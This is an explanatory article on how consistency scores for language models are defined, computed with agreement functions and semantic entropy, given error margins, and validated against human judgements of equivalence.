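# Validating Consistency Scores for Language Models Against Human Judgement

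## What a consistency score is meant to measure

A consistency score measures how often a language model gives answers with the same meaning when someone repeats or rewords a question. A company might use it to choose between two models that do equally well on accuracy tests. Reading thousands of answers would take people too long, so a program compares them and marks which ones agree, and the accuracy of the score depends on how accurately the program does this.

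Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent the same request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 five times on one day. The request contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and asked the model to check one requirement, that the study should include at least two meters, with at least 10 measurements per glucose level on each. The model could answer Satisfied, Not satisfied or Cannot determine. It answered Satisfied once, Not satisfied once and Cannot determine three times. It quoted precision studies with ten meters when it answered Satisfied, and other studies in the same document, with five meters and two replicates on each, when it answered Not satisfied.

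On the labels, the five answers plainly disagree. But a program could compare other things. Suzuki sent 70 requests of this kind, five times each. The label changed on 11 of them, the passage that the model cited as evidence on 23, and the exact text on all 70. So the model was inconsistent on 16%, 33% or 100% of the requests, depending on what the program treats as the same answer. (Suzuki's company built the system that the paper offers as a remedy, which is worth knowing, though tallies like these leave little room for interpretation.)

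### Defining consistency

Consistency scores are meant to measure how far a model's answers agree in meaning when it is given the same prompt (the text a user sends to the model) repeatedly or in equivalent wordings. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, tested both cases. They asked two chatbots 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, 30 times in the original form and 30 times in each of five reworded forms. They call consistency under repetition "semantic repeatability" and consistency under rewording "semantic reproducibility", terms that laboratories normally apply to their instruments. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.932 for repeatability and 0.962 for reproducibility. It would be odd if rewording a question made the answers more consistent, and they caution that the reproducibility score may be higher because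 they averaged the 30 answers to each rewording before comparing them, which smooths out noise.

Testing consistency with reworded prompts requires first establishing that they ask the same thing. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used two automatic filters to remove paraphrases that had changed the meaning, then had people check about 1,250 pairs of questions. Agreement was high, at 92% to 98% depending on the dataset, but a few apparent inconsistencies could still be sensible answers to slightly different questions.

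Consistency is separate from accuracy. A model that returns the same wrong answer every time is perfectly consistent. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They count an error as self-consistent only if 15 further answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same as the model's wrong default answer. In the two model families they examined, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

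*ALLMTS* (2026), a more recent example, describes a system for sorting patients by urgency and compares it with alternatives over ten runs of 50 scenarios. The system executes a clinical guideline step by step. A variant that reads the guideline as a whole was almost as consistent (0.970, against 0.974 for the full system). But the full system was right on all ten runs for 47 scenarios, compared with 43 for the variant, and the variant was wrong on all ten runs for one scenario.

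A model's average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while its answers to individual questions change. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues found that rewording the questions usually moved average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But for some models, the answers to up to 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others in the average, but a user who asks one of those questions can still get a right or wrong answer depending on the wording.

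Answers can also be consistent without using the same words. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) put 100 consumer health questions to five models ten times each. Between 76% and 99% of each model's outputs were unique strings, yet they scored 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Buskila concludes that the models were mostly paraphrasing themselves, which is probably right, but warns that even poor matches score high on this type of measure. When compared with expert reference answers, every model's answers scored 0.84 or 0.85, including those from models that earned less than half marks for correctness and safety. Answers can also share most of their words but contradict each other, as "take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" do.

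Logical consistency, by contrast, concerns answers to different questions. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of the field, describes several kinds. A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation. If it accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z, it should accept that X implies Z. If a model answered yes on every run when asked whether drug A is safer than drug B, and also when asked whether B is safer than A, it would earn a perfect consistency score on both questions while contradicting itself.

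Novikova and colleagues surveyed the literature from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers write a definition to suit their own task, some use a very broad one, and some give none. The word is also used for whether a summary matches its source document and whether a model applies the same moral values across situations. The scores discussed here are meant to measure something closest to the survey's "semantic consistency": f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same, where f(X) is the model's output for the prompt X. The outputs must be identical when a model picks from fixed labels, but free-text outputs only need to mean the same thing, and the difficulty lies in judging whether they do.

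Even when the answers are labels, different definitions of consistency can give different scores for the same answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines consistency as the share of runs that gave the most common answer, which for the glucose meter case would be three out of five, or 0.6. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses the share of pairs of answers that agree. Five answers make ten pairs, and only the three pairs among the Cannot determine answers agree, so the score would be 0.3. Both scores are correct under their own definitions, but they should not be compared with each other. The second paper has an advantage over studies of prose because its models write formulas in a formal logic, where equivalence can be determined exactly.

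### Construct and proxy

Prose has no such answer, so something observable has to stand in for sameness of meaning. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses the example of temperature, which is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a substance. People don't measure that energy directly. They read the height of a thermometer's column of liquid, which rises as the liquid warms. In social science terms, temperature is the construct, the thing that people want to know about, and the height of the column is a proxy for it.

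The usefulness of the proxy depends on its validity and repeatability. Validity is the degree to which a reading measures what its makers say it measures and supports the use people make of it. Repeatability is the tendency of the procedure to give the same result when someone repeats it. A thermometer with its scale printed two degrees too high is highly repeatable but not valid, because every reading is wrong by two degrees. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, makes the same distinction, treating systematic error as a matter of validity and random error as a matter of repeatability, which it calls "reliability". Validity also depends on the use, since a thermometer that is accurate enough for roasting a chicken may not be accurate enough for checking a fever.

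A consistency score is meant to measure a construct, sameness of meaning across a model's answers, but the program computes a proxy for it. The proxy is often the closeness of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a second model derives from the two texts. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its embedding score as a proxy for convergence in meaning, not a measure of correct reasoning. It also shows how the choice of proxy can change a study's conclusion. The study used Korean text to test a method for making a model's answers more consistent. With embedding models tuned for English, nearly everything scored close to the maximum, and the method wrongly seemed to have no effect (a standardised difference of 0.05). With a multilingual embedding model, the effect was very large (2.88 in one version of the score).

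Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels at which a measurement can go wrong: the loose background concept (the model gives steady answers), the precise definition someone chooses, the instrument, and the individual measurements. The 0.6 and the 0.3 above come from different definitions, while the Korean result comes from the instrument.

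Researchers often publish benchmarks without showing that they measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged almost half of those definitions contested, and only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and care about its score on a given test only as a sign of that. Similarly, a hospital wants to know whether two patients with the same complaint will get the same advice, and the distance between two embeddings matters only as a sign of that.

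Repeatability needs some care because a fall in a model's consistency score from one week to the next could mean that the model changed or that the program judged the same answers differently. The second is a real possibility when the program is a language model. Buskila had such a judge grade the same answers five times and computed an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the repeated grades are identical and near 0 when they vary as much as grades for different answers. It was 0.94 on one set of medical questions and 0.69 on another. That judge graded the quality of each answer rather than comparing answers with each other, but there is no obvious reason why a judge of equivalence would not have the same problem.

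### Who sets the standard

Researchers disagree about what a consistency score should be checked against, whereas a thermometer's scale can be checked against melting ice and boiling water.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, hold that consistency is the degree to which people see a model's answers as similar. They argue that every metric that compares sampled answers contains some function that estimates whether two texts mean the same thing. Research on similarity of meaning has long treated human judgement as the ground truth for that question, so it should be the ground truth for consistency too. They accept that consistency may help to predict accuracy, but they regard it as an independent property of a model and a prompt taken together. The prompt matters because answers about where the first modern Olympics took place will resemble each other more than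 answers about how language models can help in daily life. They collected ratings from 2,976 people and found that existing metrics were imperfect substitutes for those ratings.

The other camp treats consistency as worth measuring only so far as it predicts something users care about, usually correct answers or safe behaviour. A score that predicts nothing useful would be hard to justify. Wu and colleagues observe that most earlier work tests a metric by whether it separates true answers from false ones. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) test this kind of usefulness with a different sort of consistency, which is whether a model agrees with itself when it produces something and then evaluates it. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to answer the new question. Among ten models, those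 that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is an association in one clinical setting, and agreement between writing and checking is not the same as giving steady answers to a repeated question, but it is a reason not to assume that a more consistent model is safer.

The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues describe seem to settle part of this dispute. If a model gives 16 equivalent wrong answers, a consistency metric should give them a perfect score, but a test against correct answers would count that score as a failure of the metric. So correctness cannot be the standard for whether a metric measures consistency, even if correctness is why someone wanted the measurement. Wu and colleagues seem right on that narrower question.

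It also matters which people are asked. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of answers to patients' questions about respiratory disease, points out that a medically correct explanation can still be unsafe if it gives the wrong timing for seeking care. Two answers might explain an asthma attack in nearly the same sentences, but one advises seeing a doctor today and the other next week. A member of the public who rates overall closeness might score the pair as very similar, while a triage nurse would call them different answers. The public rater is judging similarity, which is a matter of degree and can be high even for two texts that contradict each other. The nurse is judging equivalence, which is whether the two texts say the same thing for the purpose at hand. Human ratings settle little until researchers have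 decided which of these judgements to ask for.

### Where consistency matters

Novikova and colleagues list medicine, law and finance as the areas where inconsistent answers do the most harm. In triage, for example, the advice determines who gets seen first. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on 6,232 clinical scenarios, altering the patient's gender or the tone of the text without changing the clinical picture. The models' recommendations shifted more than the physicians' did. Comparing models with physicians is useful because it sets a human standard of consistency, which is fairer than expecting perfection.

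In law, consistency matters even when nobody can say with confidence which answer is correct. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) took 500 disputes that had split panels of US appeals judges and asked three leading models of 2024 which side should win, 20 times per dispute. The steadiest model changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the disputes, and the least steady on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The instability is still objectionable because it leaves the outcome partly to chance. The paper recalls that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge who had settled a custody question by tossing a coin.

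*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives business examples such as warranty terms, company policies and financial disclosures, where every customer or employee should get the same answer however they phrase the question. In regulated record-keeping, even the wording of the answer may matter. Suzuki argues that if an assessment already varies from run to run, an auditor who sees a difference after a software update cannot tell whether the update caused it.

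For brainstorming, by contrast, less consistency is better. Someone who asks for a product name ten times wants different names, and Novikova and colleagues count varied, creative output among the benefits of lower consistency. They also suggest that varying answers might prompt users to think more critically and check what they read, which is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. For future work, they call for evaluations that combine automatic metrics with human judgement, since most earlier studies used automatic metrics alone. They think human judgement is especially needed when the subject is sensitive or depends on culture, and when automatic scores are already high, though they acknowledge that human raters bring their own subjectivity and biases.

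## How a consistency score is computed

Nearly all automatic consistency metrics work in three steps. A program collects several answers to one question, an agreement function scores how closely each pair of answers matches, and a formula combines the pair scores into a single number. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, consider the agreement function the weak point. They observe that researchers have put most of their effort into the formula and have taken the agreement function ready-made from software built for other tasks.

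### Producing the answers

The simplest way to get several answers is to send the same prompt repeatedly, often ten times. The answers vary because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Setting it to 0 should remove the variation, but some remains. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, cites an experiment with six models, all set to be deterministic. None returned identical text across five runs on all eight tasks, although many of the differing texts had the same meaning.

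Rewording the prompt is a harder test. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) generated 8,956 rewordings of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and kept 3,962 after an automatic filter and a manual check. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) compared rewording with a third method, which keeps the prompt fixed and varies the temperature. All eight models they tested scored higher across temperatures than across rewordings. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 82.1% across temperatures and 53.9% across rewordings, so a score means little unless it is reported with the method used to generate the answers.

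Generation settings also affect the score. Raj and colleagues (2022) measured a consistency of 37.6% for OPT-2.7B, a small model from Meta, when it always picked the most likely next token, and 14.2% when it sampled at random from the likelier tokens. High temperatures can also make it harder to detect which answers are equivalent. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that at a temperature of 1.5 many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the prompt. At that temperature, their software for detecting equivalence, normally right more than 92% of the time, was right on only 61% of a hand-checked sample.

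### The basic formula

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, worked with models that fill in a blank. They gave a model sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." and checked whether it filled both blanks with the same word. A fact with n wordings gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and the score is the share of those pairs that agree. Raj and colleagues (2022) write this as

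C = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ I(yᵢ = yⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

where yᵢ is the answer to wording i, and I is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if they are not. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, but so does n(n − 1), so the result is the same share.

The most consistent model that Elazar and colleagues tested scored 61.1%, even though models could choose only from a list of suitable answers, such as cities for a place of birth. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

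Exact matching is too strict for free text. It would even count "Paris" and "France" as a disagreement about where someone was born, though both can be true. Raj and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced the test of identity with a general agreement function f, which returns a value between 0 and 1:

C = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ f(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Exact matching is the special case in which f is I. With other choices of f, the order of the two answers can matter. "It's a spaniel" implies "It's a dog", but not the reverse, so a function that tests for implication would return 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, and the formula would give the pair half credit.

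The choice of f can affect the score more than the choice of model. For one set of answers from OPT-2.7B, the score was 90.3% with BERTScore, 37.6% with a paraphrase detector, 27.4% with an entailment model and 11.6% with a count of shared words.

### Agreement functions

**Word overlap.** BLEU was designed to evaluate machine translations, and it counts the short runs of words that two texts share. ROUGE was designed to evaluate summaries and has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single shared words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. These measures can give a low score to texts that mean the same thing. Raj and colleagues (2023) give the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which share no words and would score 0. The measures can also give a high score to answers that contradict each other, which is probably worse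 for a consistency score. "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid" share five of their six words, so ROUGE-1 gives them 0.83.

**BERTScore** converts each word into an embedding that reflects the words around it, pairs it with the closest word in the other text, and averages the closeness of the pairs. It can match "cats" with "felines". But in "The tablets are safe for children" and "The tablets are unsafe for children", every word has an identical or closely related partner, so the score will be high. Raj and colleagues (2022) point out that BERTScore measures similarity, not equivalence. It also separates models poorly. Across all their models and settings, BERTScore ranged from 85.6% to 92.3%, while the paraphrase detector's scores ranged from 4.6% to 62.2%.

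A sentence-embedding model turns each whole answer into one embedding, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, as in "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". The average cosine between the original and changed answers was 0.91. Using the answering model's own internal representations instead gave 0.87 for contradictory answers with the same ending, such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital". Turning the score into a yes-or-no verdict also requires a cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.9 would count a contradictory pair with the average score of 0.91 as consistent.

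**Paraphrase detectors** are classifiers trained on labelled pairs of sentences to judge whether one restates the other. Raj and colleagues (2022) trained theirs on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, which should help with the Paris and Madrid problem. A detector may still be too strict about extra detail. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a model might answer "Nothing" one time and "They pass through your digestive system" another. Neither paraphrases the other, but most people would treat them as the same answer.

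**Entailment and contradiction models.** An entailment model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent only if each implies the other. They first attach the question to both answers, because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. Two correct answers can still score low when one is much longer than the other. For such pairs, like "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital, Hoche and colleagues measured an average score of only 0.29. They chose these pairs to be difficult, so ordinary answers should score higher.

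A score based on contradiction is more lenient than one based on entailment, because "Drink plenty of water" and "See a doctor" are different advice but do not contradict each other. The OPT-2.7B answers scored 27.4% for entailment and 28.6% for contradiction. The remaining 44% or so would count as consistent under a contradiction score but not under an entailment score.

**LLM judges.** A language model can also take the question and both answers and classify the answers as equivalent or different. Raj and colleagues (2023) did this with Google's Flan-T5-XL, after the answering model had shortened each answer to a word or two. Shortening avoids the problem of length but could discard something important, such as how soon a patient should see a doctor. An advantage of using a judge is that researchers can specify in the prompt what counts as the same for their purpose. However, the judge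 might classify "See a doctor today" and "See a doctor soon" as equivalent on one run and different on the next.

Hoche and colleagues built their own agreement function by training an embedding model on questions together with their answers. They treated any two correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. This needs no human ratings of equivalence, but pairs of incorrect answers can't be used for training because they may or may not agree. Using the function in existing metrics improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 tests. That is decent evidence that the previous agreement functions limited those metrics, though detecting wrong answers is not the same as measuring consistency. The new function also takes less computation, since comparing ten answers requires ten runs of an embedding model but 90 runs of an entailment model,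 which has to process each of the 45 pairs in both directions.

### From pairs to a model's score

Suppose a model gives five answers to a question. Three of them (A1, A2 and A3) mean one thing and two (B1 and B2) mean another. The five answers form ten pairs. The two answers in a pair agree in three pairs of A answers and one pair of B answers, so the pairwise agreement is 4/10 = 0.40.

Wu and colleagues define scores at several levels. The score of a pair is the value of the agreement function. The score of an answer is its average agreement with the other answers to the prompt. In this example, each A answer scores 0.50 because it agrees with two of the other four, and each B answer scores 0.25 because it agrees with one. The score of the prompt is the average of its answers' scores, (3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25)/5, which is again 0.40. The model's score is the average over prompts.

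An answer's score can identify an answer that differs from the others, and a prompt's score can show which questions produce inconsistent answers. The model's average hides these differences. A model that scores 0.40 on every prompt has the same average as one that gives the same answer every time on 40% of prompts and never repeats an answer on the rest.

### Clusters and semantic entropy

Another approach sorts the answers into clusters of equivalent meaning and measures how widely they spread. Kuhn and colleagues call the result semantic entropy. They sample answers, cluster them by two-way entailment, and calculate

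SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the clusters c

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. Entropy is 0 when every answer means the same and rises as the answers spread out, so low entropy means high consistency.

Kuhn and colleagues calculate p(c) from the probabilities the model gives to its answers. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over the three texts is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers reduces it to 0.33. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so Kuhn and colleagues sometimes adjust for length.

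Users of many commercial models cannot see these probabilities. Raj and colleagues (2023) use the share of answers in each cluster instead. For the five answers, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits. The unit depends on the base of the logarithm. Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, which would give 0.67 nats for the same answers.

Entropy estimated from counts tends to be too low, because a small sample misses the rarer meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared estimates from ten answers with a probability-based estimate from 100. They reduced the error with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The basic version estimates the number of meanings as kn/(n − f), where k is the number of meanings seen,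 n the number of answers, and f the number of meanings seen only once. On a set of biomedical questions, their refined version cut the mean squared error from at least 1.64 to at most 0.83 for all five models. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, so it is safer for comparing scores based on different numbers of answers.

Clustering also assumes that equivalence is transitive, so if X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X is equivalent to Z. Software's classifications may not follow this rule. An agreement function might match "See a doctor today" with "See a doctor soon", and "See a doctor soon" with "See a doctor this month", but not the first with the last. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this. Their program compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing cluster, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. They report that this caused no noticeable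 problem in practice, which is plausible for short factual answers but less so for advice.

*HEDGE* (2025), an alternative method for models that answer questions about images, links every pair of answers that imply each other and puts each set of connected answers in one cluster, with a filter for contradictions. The order of the answers then makes no difference, but without the filter a chain of near matches could join very different answers. Liu instead uses spectral clustering, which looks for groups in the whole table of pairwise verdicts, so a single error has less effect. Liu proves that the error shrinks as the number of answers grows, but this gives little assurance with only five or ten answers. The user also has to supply or estimate the number of clusters.

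### What one misjudged pair does

In the example, a single mistake by the agreement function always changes pairwise agreement by 0.10. The change in entropy depends on which pair the function misjudges and how the program forms clusters. For the table, the program takes the answers in the order A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and applies no contradiction filter to the linked clusters.

| Mistake | Pairwise agreement | Entropy in bits, comparing with first members | Entropy in bits, linking all matches |
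|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| A1 and B1 judged the same | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0 |
| A2 and B1 judged the same | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0 |
| A1 and A2 judged different | 0.30 | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| B1 and B2 judged different | 0.30 | 1.37 | 1.37 |

With linked clusters, one false match makes a model whose answers are split three to two look perfectly consistent. If the program instead compares each answer only with the first member of each cluster, a false match between A1 and B1 gives 0.72 when A1 comes first. When A2 comes first, the program never compares A1 with B1, and the result is 0.97. The correction for unseen meanings can make an error larger. If the function wrongly separates B1 from B2, each becomes a meaning seen only once, and the estimated number of meanings rises from two to five.

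To estimate how judge errors affect pairwise agreement, Liu assumes that an LLM judge calls equivalent answers the same with probability p, and different answers the same with probability q. If the true agreement is C, the expected score is pC + q(1 − C). With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, a true agreement of 0.90 gives an expected score of 0.86, and a true agreement of 0.40 gives 0.41. If p and q are the same for two models, the gap between their expected scores is slightly smaller than the true gap, but their order stays the same.

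The judge's accuracy may differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true agreement of 0.80, but one writes answers of varying length, and the judge recognises only 75% of its equivalent pairs. That model would score 0.61, and the other 0.77. The judge's accuracy may also vary with the meaning of the answers. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) analyses this second case mathematically and finds that such variation changes how accurately anyone can estimate entropy in the worst case.

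### Scores from token probabilities

A model's token probabilities can be used to score an answer without generating others to compare it with. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next. If it strongly favours one token at every step, it would probably write much the same answer again.

Wu and colleagues measured four quantities for each token the model generated: its probability, its negative log probability, the entropy over all possible tokens, and how far the top candidate scored above the next few. They summarised each quantity over the answer by its mean, sum, minimum and maximum, then combined the resulting 16 numbers in a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human ratings. The combined score tracked those ratings about as well as the best metric based on comparing answers. The method requires access to the model's internal scores, and to score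 a whole prompt they still averaged over several answers.

These scores fail to separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning. A model might answer "Paris is France's capital" half the time and "France's capital is Paris" the other half. The entropy at the first token would be one bit, more than for the five answers above, even though both sentences give the same answer.

### Standard errors over prompts

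A score from a limited number of prompts needs a margin of error. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, derive one by treating pairwise agreement as a U-statistic, which is the average of a symmetric function over all pairs in a sample. For one prompt and n variants of it, there are n + 1 answers, and the score is

U = 2/(n(n + 1)) × Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all i < j

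where k is the agreement function. U is an unbiased estimate of θ, the expected agreement between two fresh answers. Averaging U over M prompts gives the model's score, Ū. Its standard error is s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the M prompt scores. If 100 prompts give an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.025 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85.

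They also propose a test of whether the model is perfectly consistent. The null hypothesis is θ = 1, and the test statistic is

T = √M × (Ū − 1)/s

which they say follows a standard normal distribution when the null hypothesis is true. It can't. The agreement function never exceeds 1, so its average can only be 1 if every pair scores exactly 1. All the prompt scores are then 1, s is 0, and T is 0/0. Their own proof notes that under the null hypothesis every pair scores 1, but it goes on to divide by the standard deviation anyway.

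The test also behaves oddly when the model is imperfect. If the agreement function is right, a single pair that scores below 1 disproves perfect consistency. But when exactly one prompt falls short, T is always −1, regardless of the number of prompts or the size of the shortfall, and the usual 5% test rejects only when T is below −1.645. With 100 prompts and equal shortfalls, at least three prompts must fall short before the test rejects perfect consistency.

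The interval is more useful, because most people don't expect perfect consistency and want to know how far a model falls short of it. But the interval can mislead near the top of the scale. If all 100 prompts score 1, it shrinks to a single point, even though about 3% of such prompts could still produce a disagreement and the sample might have missed them.

Another assumption is that all prompts have the same level of consistency. Raj and colleagues (2026) defend it as typical of benchmarks whose tasks are all of one kind. The assumption is hard to believe for ordinary questions, since some leave much more room for variation than others. The interval doesn't depend on it, because the standard deviation of the prompt scores already includes real differences between prompts. The interval holds for the average score as long as the prompts are a fair sample of those that matter.

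The assumption does affect whether to use a budget for more prompts or for more answers per prompt. If all prompts were alike, extra answers to the same prompts would keep narrowing the interval. If their true levels have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 30 prompts leave a standard error of at least 0.055, however many answers each one gets. An appendix to the paper gives the formula for this case, which implies that adding prompts is better than adding answers per prompt.

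The paper's experiments test AI agents on tasks such as fixing software. Two runs agree if both pass or both fail, whether or not their outputs mean the same thing, so two entirely different failed repairs count as consistent. The formulas would work equally well with an entailment model or an LLM judge as the agreement function, but the standard error reflects only the variation between prompt scores. If the agreement function regularly misses equivalent answers of unequal length, adding prompts will narrow the confidence interval without correcting that error.

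## How people rate whether two texts mean the same

To measure how often an agreement function misses equivalent answers, researchers need answer pairs that people have judged. They usually collect several ratings of each pair and combine them into a human reference, which they treat as correct when they test the function. Even careful raters can produce very different references if their instructions differ.

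### Yes-or-no labels and graded scales

The simplest method is to ask raters whether two texts mean the same, yes or no. A common alternative is a six-level scale from SemEval, a series of workshops where research teams test their software on shared tasks. *SemEval-2014 Task 10* (Agirre, Banea and colleagues, 2014) illustrates each level with an example.

| Score | Relation between the two sentences | Example |
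|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same meaning | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent, with only unimportant details differing | Troops "attempted to invade Kabul" in May 2010, and the US army "invaded Kabul" on 7 May 2010 |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent, but something important differs or is missing | John is "considered a witness but not a suspect", and John is "not a suspect anymore" |
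| 2 | Not equivalent, but some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
| 0 | Completely dissimilar | A sentence about riding with friends at dawn, and one about how beautiful sunrise is |

A graded scale records degrees of similarity that a yes-or-no label can't. Agirre and colleagues point out that a vehicle and a car are not the same, but are closer than a wave and a car. Partial credit can be a problem for a consistency score, though, when two answers contradict each other. If one answer has the birds flying out of the nest and another has them flying into it, a rater who has to choose between yes and no will say no, while one who follows the scale will give the pair 2 out of 5, or 0.4 on a scale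 from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model describes the birds ten times, five times each way. The ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 20 match and 25 contradict each other. Raters who follow the instructions for yes-or-no labels produce a pairwise agreement of 20/45 = 0.44. Raters who follow the instructions for the scale produce (20 × 1 + 25 × 0.4)/45 = 0.67.

Researchers can turn the scale into a yes-or-no label with a cut-off, but the right one is hard to choose. A cut-off of 4 would treat an attempted invasion as equivalent to an invasion, while a cut-off of 5 would separate answers that differ in a trivial detail. The line between 3 and 4 depends on which details are important, and Agirre and colleagues merged those two levels in their Spanish task because they considered the distinction subjective. The cut-off also depends on the answers' purpose. The exact date of an invasion may not matter in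 a casual conversation about history, but it would in a legal chronology, and raters can't take this into account unless someone tells them the purpose.

A graded scale can also make raters seem to disagree more than they do. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, asked 15 language researchers to rate "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" against "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe". The ratings ran from 0 to 3.5, but 13 of the 15 were below 3, the lowest level that the scale describes as any kind of equivalence. A yes-or-no question would probably have produced near agreement. The same researchers rated "Someone is grating a carrot" against "A woman is grating an orange food" from 0.5 to 4.5, with nine ratings below 3 and six at 3 or above, so a yes-or-no question would probably have divided them too.

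### Context and extra detail

Whether two short answers are equivalent often depends on the question. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" mean different things, but they are equivalent answers to a question about which teachers are retiring the most. This example comes from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022), in which raters saw a question, a Wikipedia passage, a reference answer and an answer from a question-answering system.

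The raters first said whether the system's answer was completely different from the reference. If it wasn't, they said whether it could replace the reference without losing important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous. If it could, the answer counted as equivalent. Otherwise, they answered two more questions about what the system's answer had removed or added.

A shorter version of the question, which asked only whether one answer could be used in place of the other, often confused raters, even though the overall instructions contained an exact definition. Bulian and colleagues kept the word "equivalence" out of the task because raters might interpret it in different ways.

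The passage mattered less than the question. In a sample of 100 examples, only two or three required a close reading of the passage. It does matter when the question is who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world in future. "Queen Bees" and "women" are the same answer, but only to someone who knows that Tesla used "Queen Bees" as a metaphor for women. The date can matter too. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent in June 2022 but not in July, which could affect anyone who collects a model's answers over several weeks.

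Under this definition, whether two answers are equivalent can depend on which one is the reference. Asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, a system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". Raters accepted this in place of the reference answer, "HIV/AIDS", because it added something relevant. If the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would leave out something important. This suits marking answers against a reference, but when a model answers the same question twice, neither answer is the reference. Researchers who want to use this test for consistency would have to apply it in both directions and decide what to do when a pair passes in only one.

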